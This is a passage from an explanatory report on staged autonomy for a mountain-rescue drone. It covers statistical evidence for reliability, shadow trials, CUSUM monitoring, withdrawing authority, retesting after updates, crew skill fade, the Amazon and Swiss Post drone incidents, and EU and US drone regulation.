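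θ(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With a target of 0.1% and a tolerable rate of 1%, the rescue service would need these runs to reach 95% confidence:

| Confidence before the trial that the rate is at most 0.1% | Failure-free flights needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

Someone who starts with 90% confidence that the system is safe needs 83 flights, compared with 299 under the simple formula, and someone who starts with 10% needs 569. The 90% must therefore come from evidence, such as how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. The project manager's enthusiasm doesn't justify reducing the number of flights.

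The method can also apply evidence from one version or place to another. In one example in the 2020 paper, a self-driving car completes 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the first version started with 90% confidence that it met a very ambitious target, while the new version starts with only the weaker assumption that it is probably no worse.

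*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. The example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under that assumption, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter could replace only about 120 in summer. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but a large record can lose most of its value when conditions change, even if the task and the software stay the same.

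### Building a case and limiting the harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each to evidence. Salako and Muhammad suggest using statistical results like theirs to support some of the smaller claims. For the rescue drone, the main claim could be that approved drops over snow are no more dangerous than drops by hand. That claim would depend on smaller ones about the planner's drop points, the commander's ability to catch bad ones, and the reliability of the hook.

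The method makes weak points easier to find. If the case cites 60 trial drops as evidence about the planner, a reviewer can ask whether the same pilot flew them all. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, which requires assessors to deal explicitly with "defeaters", the reasons an argument might be wrong. A long, well-organised document can make thin evidence look stronger than it is, so the outside safety officer should look for defeaters as well as check that every claim has a reference.

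Reducing the harm of each failure is often easier than proving that failures are very rare. Suppose the service wants to show that fewer than one drop in 2,000 hits a person. Testing this directly would take 5,990 drops without a hit. But a pack can hit someone only if it lands in the wrong place, so the service can multiply the chance that a pack is misplaced by the chance that a misplaced pack hits someone. It could show that the first is below 1% with 299 accurate drops, and that the second is below 5% by deliberately misplacing 59 packs among dummies without hitting any. The product is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

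This calculation doesn't assume that two safeguards fail independently, because the second trial includes only packs that have already gone astray. But the deliberate misses have to resemble real ones. The combined confidence is only 90%, because each of the two results has a 5% risk of being wrong. Using a softer pack or requiring drops to be farther from people would reduce the harm again without extra flights.

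Keeping the number of early drops small also limits the risk. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure is 87% over 200 drops but 18% over 20. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar argument for new airliners. Flight tests can't show that an aircraft type will be safe over its whole life, but they may support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. Safe operation in that period then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this kind of gradual extension for new systems in general, with self-driving cars as the example.

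A record of live drops can't justify the first ones, because the people under the drone would be part of the test before any such record existed. Even 20 drops without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, since software that fails on 5% of drops has a 36% chance of completing 20 successfully. The service needs to make a good case for the first small grant of autonomy using trials that put nobody at risk.

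### Why good advice is weak evidence for safe action

All these methods work best when the future task is the same as the past one. A new stage changes the task, because software that advises and software that acts can fail in different ways.

Suppose the drop planner proposes an unsafe point in 4% of cases, or eight of the 200 proposals in the advice stage. The payload operator, who watches the video and aims each drop by hand, corrects six of them, so the service records two bad drops, or 1%. The service then lets the software release the pack once the commander approves. Over another 200 proposals, the commander, who sees a finished proposal on a screen, catches only four of the eight unsafe ones. The rate of bad drops doubles to 2%, although the planner's error rate hasn't changed.

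The record from the advice stage measured the planner and the payload operator together. It left out everything the operator did without thinking, such as waiting for a gust to pass or noticing that the drone had drifted. Once the software controls the hook, it can release a pack too late, act on an expired approval or drop a second pack after a lost confirmation. None of these failures could have appeared while the software only gave advice, so even 10,000 good suggestions would provide no evidence about them.

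Some of the evidence remains useful:

| Evidence from the advice stage | What carries over | Trial that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rates for each kind of ground | The rates, for the same software and conditions | Flights over pairs and groups, since a drop also depends on finding the casualty's companions |
| The planner's original proposals | How often they were unsafe, if someone judged each one before the crew changed it | Recording proposed drops without releasing anything |
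| How often the payload operator corrected a bad proposal | Very little, because approving is a different job | Exercises with planted faults |
| Where packs landed after release by hand | How packs fall in different winds | Test drops in which the software opens the hook |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. The next stage depends on whether the commander refuses bad requests. A crew that has worked well with the planner for two winters will feel ready for that stage, and may well be, but its members have practised a different skill, correcting drop points by hand.

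### Recording actions without carrying them out

The most useful new trial is a form of shadow running in which the software goes through the whole action but can't open the hook. On each flight, it chooses a drop point, runs the limit checks, and records when it would have released the pack. On a real rescue, the payload operator still releases the pack by hand, without seeing the software's choice. On other flights, a volunteer or a dummy can play the casualty. This gives the service a trial from all 200 flights a year instead of only the 30 with a real drop, so it could complete 299 trials in 18 months.

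A reviewer has to judge each recorded drop even though no pack fell. The reviewer can calculate where the pack would have landed from the drone's position, speed and measured wind in the flight log, and can check the video to see who was nearby. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after the software brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used. The rescue service can test its own model by calculating the landing points of packs that did fall and comparing them with the marks in the snow.

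The reviewer should also judge the drops that the crew decided against, because the software is most likely to be wrong when an experienced operator sees a reason not to drop a pack.

The service can't tell from recorded actions whether the hook works or how the commander behaves when an approval has real consequences. It needs to test the hook with drops on an empty slope, with dummies as casualties and the software in control of the release. It needs to test the commander in exercises with planted faults on the screen that the crew will use in the new stage. The service should issue a first grant only when all three trials have met their criteria, and should limit it to perhaps 20 drops over snow in light wind.

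The same approach would work for the step from approval to supervision. Suppose the commander has refused six of 300 requests, all correctly, but took more than 20 seconds to refuse two of them. With a 20-second countdown, the drone would have dropped those two packs. Two failures in 300 requests are evidence only that the failure rate is below about 2%, and a commander who no longer had to approve each drop might also have been too late to stop the other four. The service would have to run the countdown as an exercise, with the hook disabled, to find out.

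## Narrowing or withdrawing authority

The rescue service needs 299 failure-free trials before its software may release packs, but one phone call should be enough to withdraw that authority. If the service suspends a sound planner by mistake, the payload operator releases packs by hand for a few weeks, but if it keeps using a faulty one, the next pack may hit someone.

Waiting for statistical proof of a fault would also take too long. Two bad drops among a year's 30 would be strong evidence that the failure rate had risen above 1%. But if the software started misplacing one pack in ten, the second bad drop would come after 20 drops on average, or eight months.

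If authority is easy to withdraw, good software will sometimes lose it. A planner that fails on 0.5% of drops, half the tolerable rate, has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 200 drops. If every failure grounded the drone for months, crews would have a reason not to report failures. The service should therefore treat a withdrawal as a pause to find the cause. Anyone on the crew may start the pause, but only the head of operations may end it.

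### Triggers

The service should agree on the triggers in advance, for the same reason that it fixes its advancement criteria in advance.

| Trigger | Example | Immediate step | Before authority returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A pack lands 3 metres from a companion | The software releases no more packs | The service finds the cause and tests a fix, and the outside safety officer agrees |
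| Leaving the approved conditions | The wind rises to 10 metres per second | The drone keeps the pack | The wind stays below 8 metres per second for several minutes |
| Rising error rate | The detector misses more people over snow | The payload operator searches the whole image, and software releases stop | The service explains the rise or completes a new trial |
| Loss of monitoring data | The log stops recording proposed drops | The software only gives advice | Recording works again, and a reviewer has checked the gap |
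| Software change | The supplier installs a new detector | The old grant expires | The service retests everything the change could affect |

If the detector gets worse, drops also stop, because the drop planner depends on it. Missing data triggers a narrowing or withdrawal of authority because a log that has stopped recording failures looks the same as a log from a month without failures.

### Watching for gradual decline

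A drone's performance can decline without any single alarming event, for example because a lens gets scratched or spring snow becomes patchier than the snow in the trials. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal such a decline by keeping a running score that rises after each failure and falls a little after each success.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the CUSUM for outcomes that either succeed or fail. If *p*₀ is the normal failure rate and *p*₁ the lowest unacceptable one, a failure adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) to the score and a success adds ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is negative. Wald's test adds the same amounts, but a CUSUM score never goes below zero. Without that floor, two good winters would lower the score so much that a decline in the third could go unnoticed for months.

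The rescue detector normally misses 5% of people over snow, and the service wants to know if that rises to 15%. Each miss then adds ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10, and each success subtracts 0.11. With an alarm limit of 3, one run of flights might look like this:

| Flights | Result | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | All found | 0 |
| 8 | Missed | 1.10 |
| 9–14 | All found | 0.44 |
| 15 | Missed | 1.54 |
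| 16–19 | All found | 1.10 |
| 20 | Missed | 2.20 |
| 21–22 | Both found | 1.98 |
| 23 | Missed | 3.08, alarm |

A limit of 2 would have raised the alarm three flights earlier, and a limit of 4 would not have raised it yet. The lower limit also produces more false alarms:

| Alarm limit | Average flights before a false alarm, if the miss rate is still 5% | Average flights before an alarm, if it has risen to 15% | Extra people missed by then |
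|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 152 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 520 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1,515 | 49 | 4.9 |

Suppose the service makes 100 flights a year over snow for which it knows where the person was. At a limit of 2, it would have a false alarm about every 18 months and notice the decline in under three months. At a limit of 4, it would have a false alarm about every 15 years but take six months to notice the decline. A false alarm leads to a few days of checks, while a missed climber may die, so the lower limit seems better. *KAISEN* (2026), on monitoring clinical risk models, similarly warns against aiming for zero false alarms. Its strictest setting achieved that in one group of patients, but a degraded model would have kept scoring patients until the decline was noticed.

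*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied the method to the sensitivity of a cancer detector and reported few false alarms and short delays. The method is much slower for rare failures. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) used it to track newborns in poor condition at a British hospital. Among first-time mothers the normal rate was 0.6%, and the chart needed an average of 710 births to detect a rise to 0.9%. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 increased the average gap between false alarms from 1,730 births to 4,420, but it also lengthened the average detection delay to 1,300 births. A drone service with 200 flights a year would take three and a half years to reach even 710 flights. The chart therefore suits missed people better than misplaced packs, which are rarer, and the service should investigate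 every misplaced pack as an incident.

An alarm can go off even when the software hasn't got worse. Sibanda and Sibanda recommend checking the data first. In drone operations, the cause could be a reviewer who has started counting misses differently.

On many real searches, the service never learns whom the detector missed. For such situations, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor based on how much predictive models disagree. They designed it to ignore changes in the data that don't make predictions worse. An alarm from such a monitor would give the rescue service a good reason to fly a test over hidden volunteers that week.

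### What an update does to earlier evidence

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their motors in light rain at a test range in Oregon and fell from 217 and 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), American investigators found that a software update had made the drones' lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, more prone to false readings in rain. These readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software stopped the propellers. An earlier model also had two switches that closed on touching the ground, and its software required two of the three sensors to indicate a landing. Amazon disputes that keeping the switches would have prevented the crashes.

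After such an update, earlier flights in rain are no longer good evidence about landing in rain, even if nobody meant to change how the drone lands. The service should ask which functions a change could affect, and under which conditions:

| Change | Evidence it voids | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector or new thermal camera | Detection rates, confidence scores and the drop trials that relied on them | Full trials on each kind of ground |
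| New method of choosing drop points | How often proposals are unsafe | New flights with recorded drops; detection rates still stand |
| Lower alarm threshold | Miss and false-alarm rates at the old threshold | Recalculation from stored scores, then a check that the crew can keep up |
| Heavier pack | Landing points and stopping distances | Test drops and braking tests |
| New approval screen | How often commanders refuse faulty requests | Exercises with planted faults |
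| Corrected spelling in a menu | None, if the supplier can prove that nothing else changed | A short check flight |

Retraining belongs in the first row even if the supplier adds only a little training data. An engineer can often trace what a changed line of code affects, but retraining can alter a neural network's response to any image. The detector shouldn't keep learning during missions either, because the service would then be flying a version nobody had tested.

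Replaying stored flights through the new version is an easy first test. The reviewer should compare which people each version found, as well as the totals. If the old detector missed eight people in 160 and the new one finds those eight but misses eight others, the miss rate is unchanged, but the crew's knowledge of where to look harder is out of date. Replay is less useful for testing a search planner, since a different plan would have sent the camera somewhere else.

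Regulators can approve the retesting as well as the change. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that in March 2025 the FAA approved a test plan covering numerous software updates to Amazon's drone, including changes to its height sensing. Amazon said it had evaluated the changes in more than 5,000 test flights. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices seek advance approval for specified changes and the method for testing them. Once approved, those changes can be made without a new application. A rescue service could make a similar agreement with its supplier, for example that a retrained detector must pass a fixed set of flights the supplier has never seen.

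### Reducing authority in flight

Between flights, the head of operations can narrow a grant by rewriting it, perhaps to exclude night drops until the service has replaced a worn camera. There is no time for that during a flight, so the software needs a fallback for each function. If the wind sensor fails, the drone continues to search but does not drop the pack. If the detector fails, the payload operator searches by eye while the drone flies its planned route. The crew can reduce the software's authority further at any time, but after a fault nobody should restore it until the drone has landed.

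Handing all control back to the pilot at once can be dangerous. Suppose a drone is flying towards a slope at 10 metres per second when its navigation software fails. If the pilot needs eight seconds to understand the situation, the drone travels 80 metres before the pilot acts. If a simple backup controller instead starts braking after half a second, at 3 metres per second squared, the drone stops within about 22 metres and hovers until the pilot is ready to take over.

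Amazon's drone has a limited form of runtime assurance. Its monitoring computer can transfer control to a backup controller and send the drone home, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries*. This fallback would help little against false height readings if the backup used the same sensor.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. At a light show in Orlando on 21 December 2024, some of the 500 drones collided and one seriously injured a child. The crew hadn't sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by seven degrees. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records that the pilot let the remaining drones finish, judging this safer than pausing the show and recovering them along their set paths. They landed without further incident, although that doesn't prove the pilot chose correctly. The FAA suspended the company's permission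 for such shows and later issued new permission limited to a single site, according to FOX 35's *Universal Orlando drones*. Before take-off, an operator should plan how to stop safely during each part of a flight.

### Whether the crew can still do the work

Returning a task to people helps only if they can still do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, argues that physical skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of adjustments, so an expert who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become a beginner again. People also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary work.

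People also need current knowledge of the process they are taking over. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. She also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills learned from manual control, which their successors would never acquire. A payload operator who joins the rescue service after software has taken over the drops would be in the same position as those successors.

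Later evidence supports much of this, with one qualification. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Drone crews may therefore need more practice at planning a search than at steering.

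Skill at visual search may fade too. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas (growths) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The doctors' task closely resembles the payload operator's, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

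Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. Classroom teaching isn't enough, because people forget knowledge that they never use. The rescue service could divide the practice by task:

- **Searching:** on one training flight in five, the payload operator searches each slope before the software's marks appear.
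- **Dropping:** each payload operator releases two packs a month by hand, some of them in wind near the limit.
- **Planning:** each commander plans a whole search without the software once a month, using an old case with a known outcome.
- **Taking over:** the exercise in which an instructor switches off the planner is extended to other functions, at a safe height and without warning.

These numbers are only a starting point, and the service should adjust them if scores fall between sessions. It should also stop listing as a fallback anyone who hasn't practised recently. If nobody on shift can release a pack by hand, the casualty gets no pack when the software fails, and the service should state this in the grant. Bainbridge argues that systems that almost never fail may need the greatest investment in training, though training will seem hardest to justify for them.

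### The Swiss Post drones

Swiss Post's medical drones were grounded twice in 2019. The drones, built and flown by the American company Matternet, carried laboratory samples between hospitals. On 25 January, one lost its GPS signal over Zurich, stopped its motors and came down by parachute on the lake. Swissinfo (2019) gives the cause as a short circuit. The companies suspended all flights while Matternet duplicated the GPS, the compass and their power circuit. The Swiss aviation regulator approved the changes on 8 March and flights resumed on 15 April, according to IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019).

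On 9 May, another drone crashed about a minute after take-off. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* describes how vibrations of unknown origin made two motion sensors disagree. The drone had three such sensors, but its software, based on a 2017 version, could use only two at a time, so it couldn't tell which one was wrong. The emergency system stopped the motors and released the parachute. A sharp edge cut the parachute line, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where children were playing. Nobody was hurt, but two teachers about 50 metres away hadn't heard the warning signal.

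The repairs after the first crash dealt with the faulty circuit but left an abrupt fallback in place. In January the drone was still flying steadily when its motors stopped, and STSB thought a powered landing might have been possible. The person supervising the flight could not intervene in either case. The board recommended that the drone try to end a flight in a controlled way before releasing the parachute. Refusing updates can also be dangerous, because newer software could compare all three sensors. The board therefore recommended that operators of higher-risk flights follow manufacturers' safety bulletins.

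The two companies grounded the drones themselves, but the regulator set conditions for their return. Matternet had to strengthen the parachute system, have a third party validate it and inspect it regularly. The regulator also cut the maximum speed from 20 to 16 metres per second. Matternet fitted a louder siren, lowered the wind limit by 20% and began checking every flight log automatically. Swiss Post announced that an independent board of experts had found no reason to keep the drones grounded, but had recommended outside oversight and a right for Swiss Post to audit Matternet. Flights restarted in Lugano on 27 January 2020, after more than 2,000 test flights.

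Nobody had found the source of the vibrations by then, and the investigators still hadn't when they published their final report in June 2023. Resuming was defensible because a stronger parachute reduces the harm from a failure whatever its cause. Matternet also switched to the two sensors that were better protected from vibration and kept the third as a backup. That makes a false disagreement less likely, but it may have left a weakness, because comparing the two main sensors still won't reveal which is wrong if they do disagree. Even if all 2,000 test flights went perfectly, they would support only a failure rate below about one in 670 flights.

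## Getting civil drone operations approved

The rescue service can decide for itself whether its software may propose a drop point, but it needs the aviation authority's permission to fly the drone out of the pilot's sight or drop anything from it. The authority is mainly concerned that the drone might hit someone on the ground or collide with another aircraft. An approved operation may still be a poor way to find people, because planning software that sends the drone to the wrong valley creates neither danger.

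### How regulators grade autonomy

The EU's main regulation on flying drones, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, which corresponds to a human out of the loop. It has no scale of autonomy. The official guidance classes a programmed route that the pilot can interrupt as automatic, and it doesn't count a flight home after a lost link as autonomous either. The rescue drone's flights therefore aren't autonomous under EU law at any of the three stages. They wouldn't become autonomous if the commander began supervising drops instead of approving them, as long as the pilot could still intervene.

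JARUS, the international group of drone regulators, has a scale. According to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, the group wrote it because the word "autonomy" had caused so much confusion. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** a person does everything.
- **Level 1:** the machine assists, for example by supplying information.
- **Level 2:** the machine takes over part of the task, but a person remains in charge of it.
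- **Level 3:** the machine performs the function while a person monitors it and intervenes if necessary.
- **Level 4:** the machine performs the function and alerts a person only if there is a problem.
- **Level 5:** the machine performs the function and nobody can intervene in time.

The JARUS method also covers what the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator each have to do at every level.

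The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for artificial intelligence, which it described in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or affecting a decision. Level 1 AI assists people with information or decisions. At Level 2, people and AI work together, and the AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time.

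None of these schemes was built around the moment of approval, so the matches below are approximate:

| Arrangement | JARUS level | EASA AI level | Autonomous operation in EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | 0 | No |
| Perception stage | 1 | 1 | No |
| Decision-support stage | 1 or 2 | 1 | No |
| Human-authorised action | 2 | 2 | No |
| Supervised action | 3, or 4 if the person waits for an alert | 2 | No |
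| Action with no chance to intervene | 5 | 3 | Yes, if the pilot can't intervene in the flight |

EASA's Level 2 includes both human-authorised and supervised action, so the service would have to ask the supplier of a Level 2 drop planner whether the drone drops the pack if the commander does nothing.

### One application in Europe

Regulation 2019/947 divides drone operations into three categories by risk. In the open category, operators need no prior authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground, normally remain in sight and drop nothing. The certified category covers the most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft. The specific category covers most operations between these two, and usually requires an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The rescue drone falls into the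 specific category because it flies out of sight and drops packs.

A public rescue service might not need this authorisation. EU aviation law exempts search and rescue carried out under a member state's control, although a state may choose to apply the EU rules. Here we assume that the service's country has chosen to apply them.

Applicants usually assess risk using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS developed. They work out how dangerous a loss of control would be for people on the ground and how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. Together, these two risks determine how much evidence the authority requires.

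The applicant looks up the ground-risk class in a table, using the drone's size and speed and the population density of the area. In version 2.5 of SORA, a drone 1.5 metres across with a top speed of 20 metres per second is in class 3 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre, and in class 5 over a village with 300. The most densely populated part of the flight area and its safety buffer determines the class, even if the drone spends only a minute there. A parachute or other measure that makes an impact less harmful can lower the class if the applicant can show that it works.

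Air risk has four classes, from *a* for airspace where other aircraft are very unlikely to *d* for the busiest. Low flights over open country outside controlled airspace are normally in class *b*, and those close to a heliport are in class *c*. The two risks then combine into a SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which runs from I to VI:

| Flight area | Ground-risk class | Air-risk class | SAIL |
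|---|---|---|---|
| Empty high valley | 3 | b | II |
| The same valley, with a village under the route | 5 | b | IV |
| The village route, with a parachute that lowers the class by one | 4 | b | III |
| Empty valley beside the rescue helicopter's base | 3 | c | IV |

The village and the heliport each raise the SAIL by two levels, although the drone and its software are the same in every row.

SORA 2.5 has 17 safety objectives, and the SAIL determines how strictly the applicant has to meet each of them. Four show the difference between an empty valley and a village:

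| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| Sound operating procedures | Medium | High |
| A trained crew | Low | Medium |
| A safe and reliable design | Not required | Medium |
| Controls and displays that suit the crew's task | Low | Medium |

These grades cover both how good a safeguard has to be and how well the applicant has to prove it. For low assurance, the applicant generally declares that the safeguard is good enough. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as tests or experience, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check the claim.

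The air-risk class also sets how much of the collision risk the drone's means of avoiding other aircraft should remove: at least about a third in class *b*, about two thirds in class *c* and nine tenths in class *d*. The service's 30 staged encounters with other aircraft could support a claim that its drone meets the target, but only for the kinds of aircraft it tested. If all of those aircraft broadcast their positions, the trial wouldn't show that the drone can avoid a paraglider that doesn't.

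JARUS also linked each SAIL to a tolerable rate of losing control: about once in 100 flight hours at SAIL II, once in 1,000 at SAIL III and once in 10,000 at SAIL IV. If flight hours were the only evidence, the failure-free formula would require about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 hours without a loss of control to support these rates with 95% confidence. If the service's 200 flights a year last half an hour each, reaching those totals would take three, 30 or 300 years. For the village route, the service would therefore depend on the manufacturer's design evidence and on flights by other customers.

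The service can still use much of its own evidence in the application. The 50 deliberate link failures support its emergency procedures, and the exercises with planted faults help show that the commander can use the approval screen. The detection rates matter much less. Even if the detector missed every climber, the ground-risk and air-risk classes would stay the same, because a missed climber isn't an aviation hazard.

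Changing from approved to supervised drops wouldn't alter those classes either. But an operator in the specific category has to apply for an updated authorisation when it makes a significant change to the operation or its safeguards. If the original application relied on the commander's approval to protect people near the drop point, removing that approval is a significant change.

### European rules for the AI itself

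SORA evaluates an operation as a whole and is little help to an inspector checking whether a neural network was trained on suitable images. EASA is working on separate rules for that, and on 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and EASA hopes eventually to use the same framework across aviation. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a further proposal, due in 2026, would put the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's list of its work for the September 2026 conference included only the first proposal.

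EASA develops guidance in a series of concept papers. Its earlier papers covered Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or not present at all, and took comments until 12 August. The guidance isn't law, but applicants can't ignore it, because by 2023 EASA was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions.

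EASA proposes in its conference paper that the evidence for an AI system should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. It wants applicants to describe the system's intended function, limits, training data and validation, as well as the human role and how the operator will monitor the system in use. A grant of authority for the rescue drone already contains several of these descriptions. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

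EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified. By this reasoning, the rescue detector would need qualification even at the perception stage if it were used in a safety-related activity, because nobody checks all the ground it leaves unmarked.

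### Part 108 in the United States

Commercial operators of small drones in the United States mostly fly under Part 107, a 2016 FAA rule for aircraft up to 55 pounds. The pilot has to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains that the rule would let operators make these flights below 400 feet without waivers or exemptions, using drones of up to 1,320 pounds.

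Part 108 is not yet in force. Congress required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. The FAA missed that deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, since 10 July. The final version may differ from the proposal described here.

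The proposal assumes a highly automated aircraft and defines two jobs for people, rather than grading autonomy. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. A flight coordinator directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary. Neither needs a pilot certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe.

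In the rescue service, the head of operations would probably become the supervisor and the remote pilot the flight coordinator. The mission commander has no counterpart, because neither job includes deciding whether a casualty needs a pack.

The flight coordinator would also have less control than the remote pilot has now. Coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system, and operators objected that a skilled pilot could then no longer take over, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). This matters to the rescue service because its fallback for a navigation fault is a pilot who takes over by hand. The service would need either a drone that can recover by itself or a different kind of permission.

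#### How many drones one person may oversee

According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), section 108.210(b) of the proposal bars an operator from assigning a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The proposal sets no single number of drones per person, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. An applicant would presumably have to provide evidence that the one-to-many formula omits, such as how long drones wait for attention when two of them fail at the same time.

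The larger numbers in the proposal limit an organisation's whole fleet. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists maximums of 100 active aircraft for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveying and 10 for agriculture under an operating permit, the simpler of two authorisations. A larger fleet needs an operating certificate, which brings more FAA oversight and requires a formal safety management system. The fleet limit doesn't by itself allow a delivery company to put one coordinator in charge of all 100 drones.

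The FAA's draft rule might require some operators to use more staff than they do now. Zoldi, in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, reports experts' complaint that the draft sometimes limits a supervisor to one drone, even if the drone flies itself. Public safety agencies and utilities already oversee large fleets from central sites under waivers. The experts were right to want staffing limits tied to evidence about safe supervision, though their complaint comes from an industry meeting and industry has an interest in lower staffing.

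#### Where the rescue drone would fit

The closest match is a permit for "civic interest" operations. It allows up to 25 active aircraft, each weighing up to 110 pounds, over areas in the three least populated of five categories. A single drone over a mountain is well within these limits, but the operator must work under a government contract, which a volunteer team might not have.

Planning the location is the harder requirement. Operators would fly from designated sites with controlled access, and the FAA would have to approve each operating area, including its boundaries and the approximate number of flights a day. A rescue crew often launches from wherever the road ends and can't know in advance which valley it will search. The rescue service could apply for its whole district and list several car parks as launch sites, but it would have to show that it had adequate radio coverage and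 a lost-link procedure across that area.

The proposal would also change which aircraft must give way. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but in some circumstances crewed aircraft that don't would have to yield to drones. There would be exceptions for flights to and from airports and heliports, the busier classes of controlled airspace, and the most densely populated areas, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

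The rescue service would be safer adopting AOPA's position, whatever the final rule requires. The pilot of a light aircraft may not see a small drone against a mountainside, and a right of way doesn't help if the pilot doesn't know the drone is there.

#### What happens to waivers

Part 108 would add to Part 107 for flights within sight but largely replace its waivers for flights beyond sight. The FAA would stop issuing these waivers, and existing ones would remain valid until they expired or a transition period ended. In October 2025, DLA Piper reported that industry associations saw no clear way for current waiver holders to move to Part 108 and wanted a simpler path that recognised proven safety records. The drone industry's main association was still asking for transition provisions when the December 2026 deadline passed.

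### Whether a good record earns wider permission

Staged autonomy requires good evidence from one step before moving to the next. Regulators generally don't apply this approach to individual applicants. In SORA, 10,000 safe flights over a village don't lower its ground-risk class, because the same number of people still live there. The permit limits in Part 108 depend on the aircraft's weight, the fleet and the population below, so a newcomer and a company with years of safe flights would start with the same limits.

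A record has a more limited use, as proof that an applicant has met a requirement. Under SORA, experience can support a claim of medium assurance, and long flight logs can help show that a design is reliable. The service might therefore use its three good years over empty valleys to meet some of the objectives for the village route, but it would still have to meet all the others.

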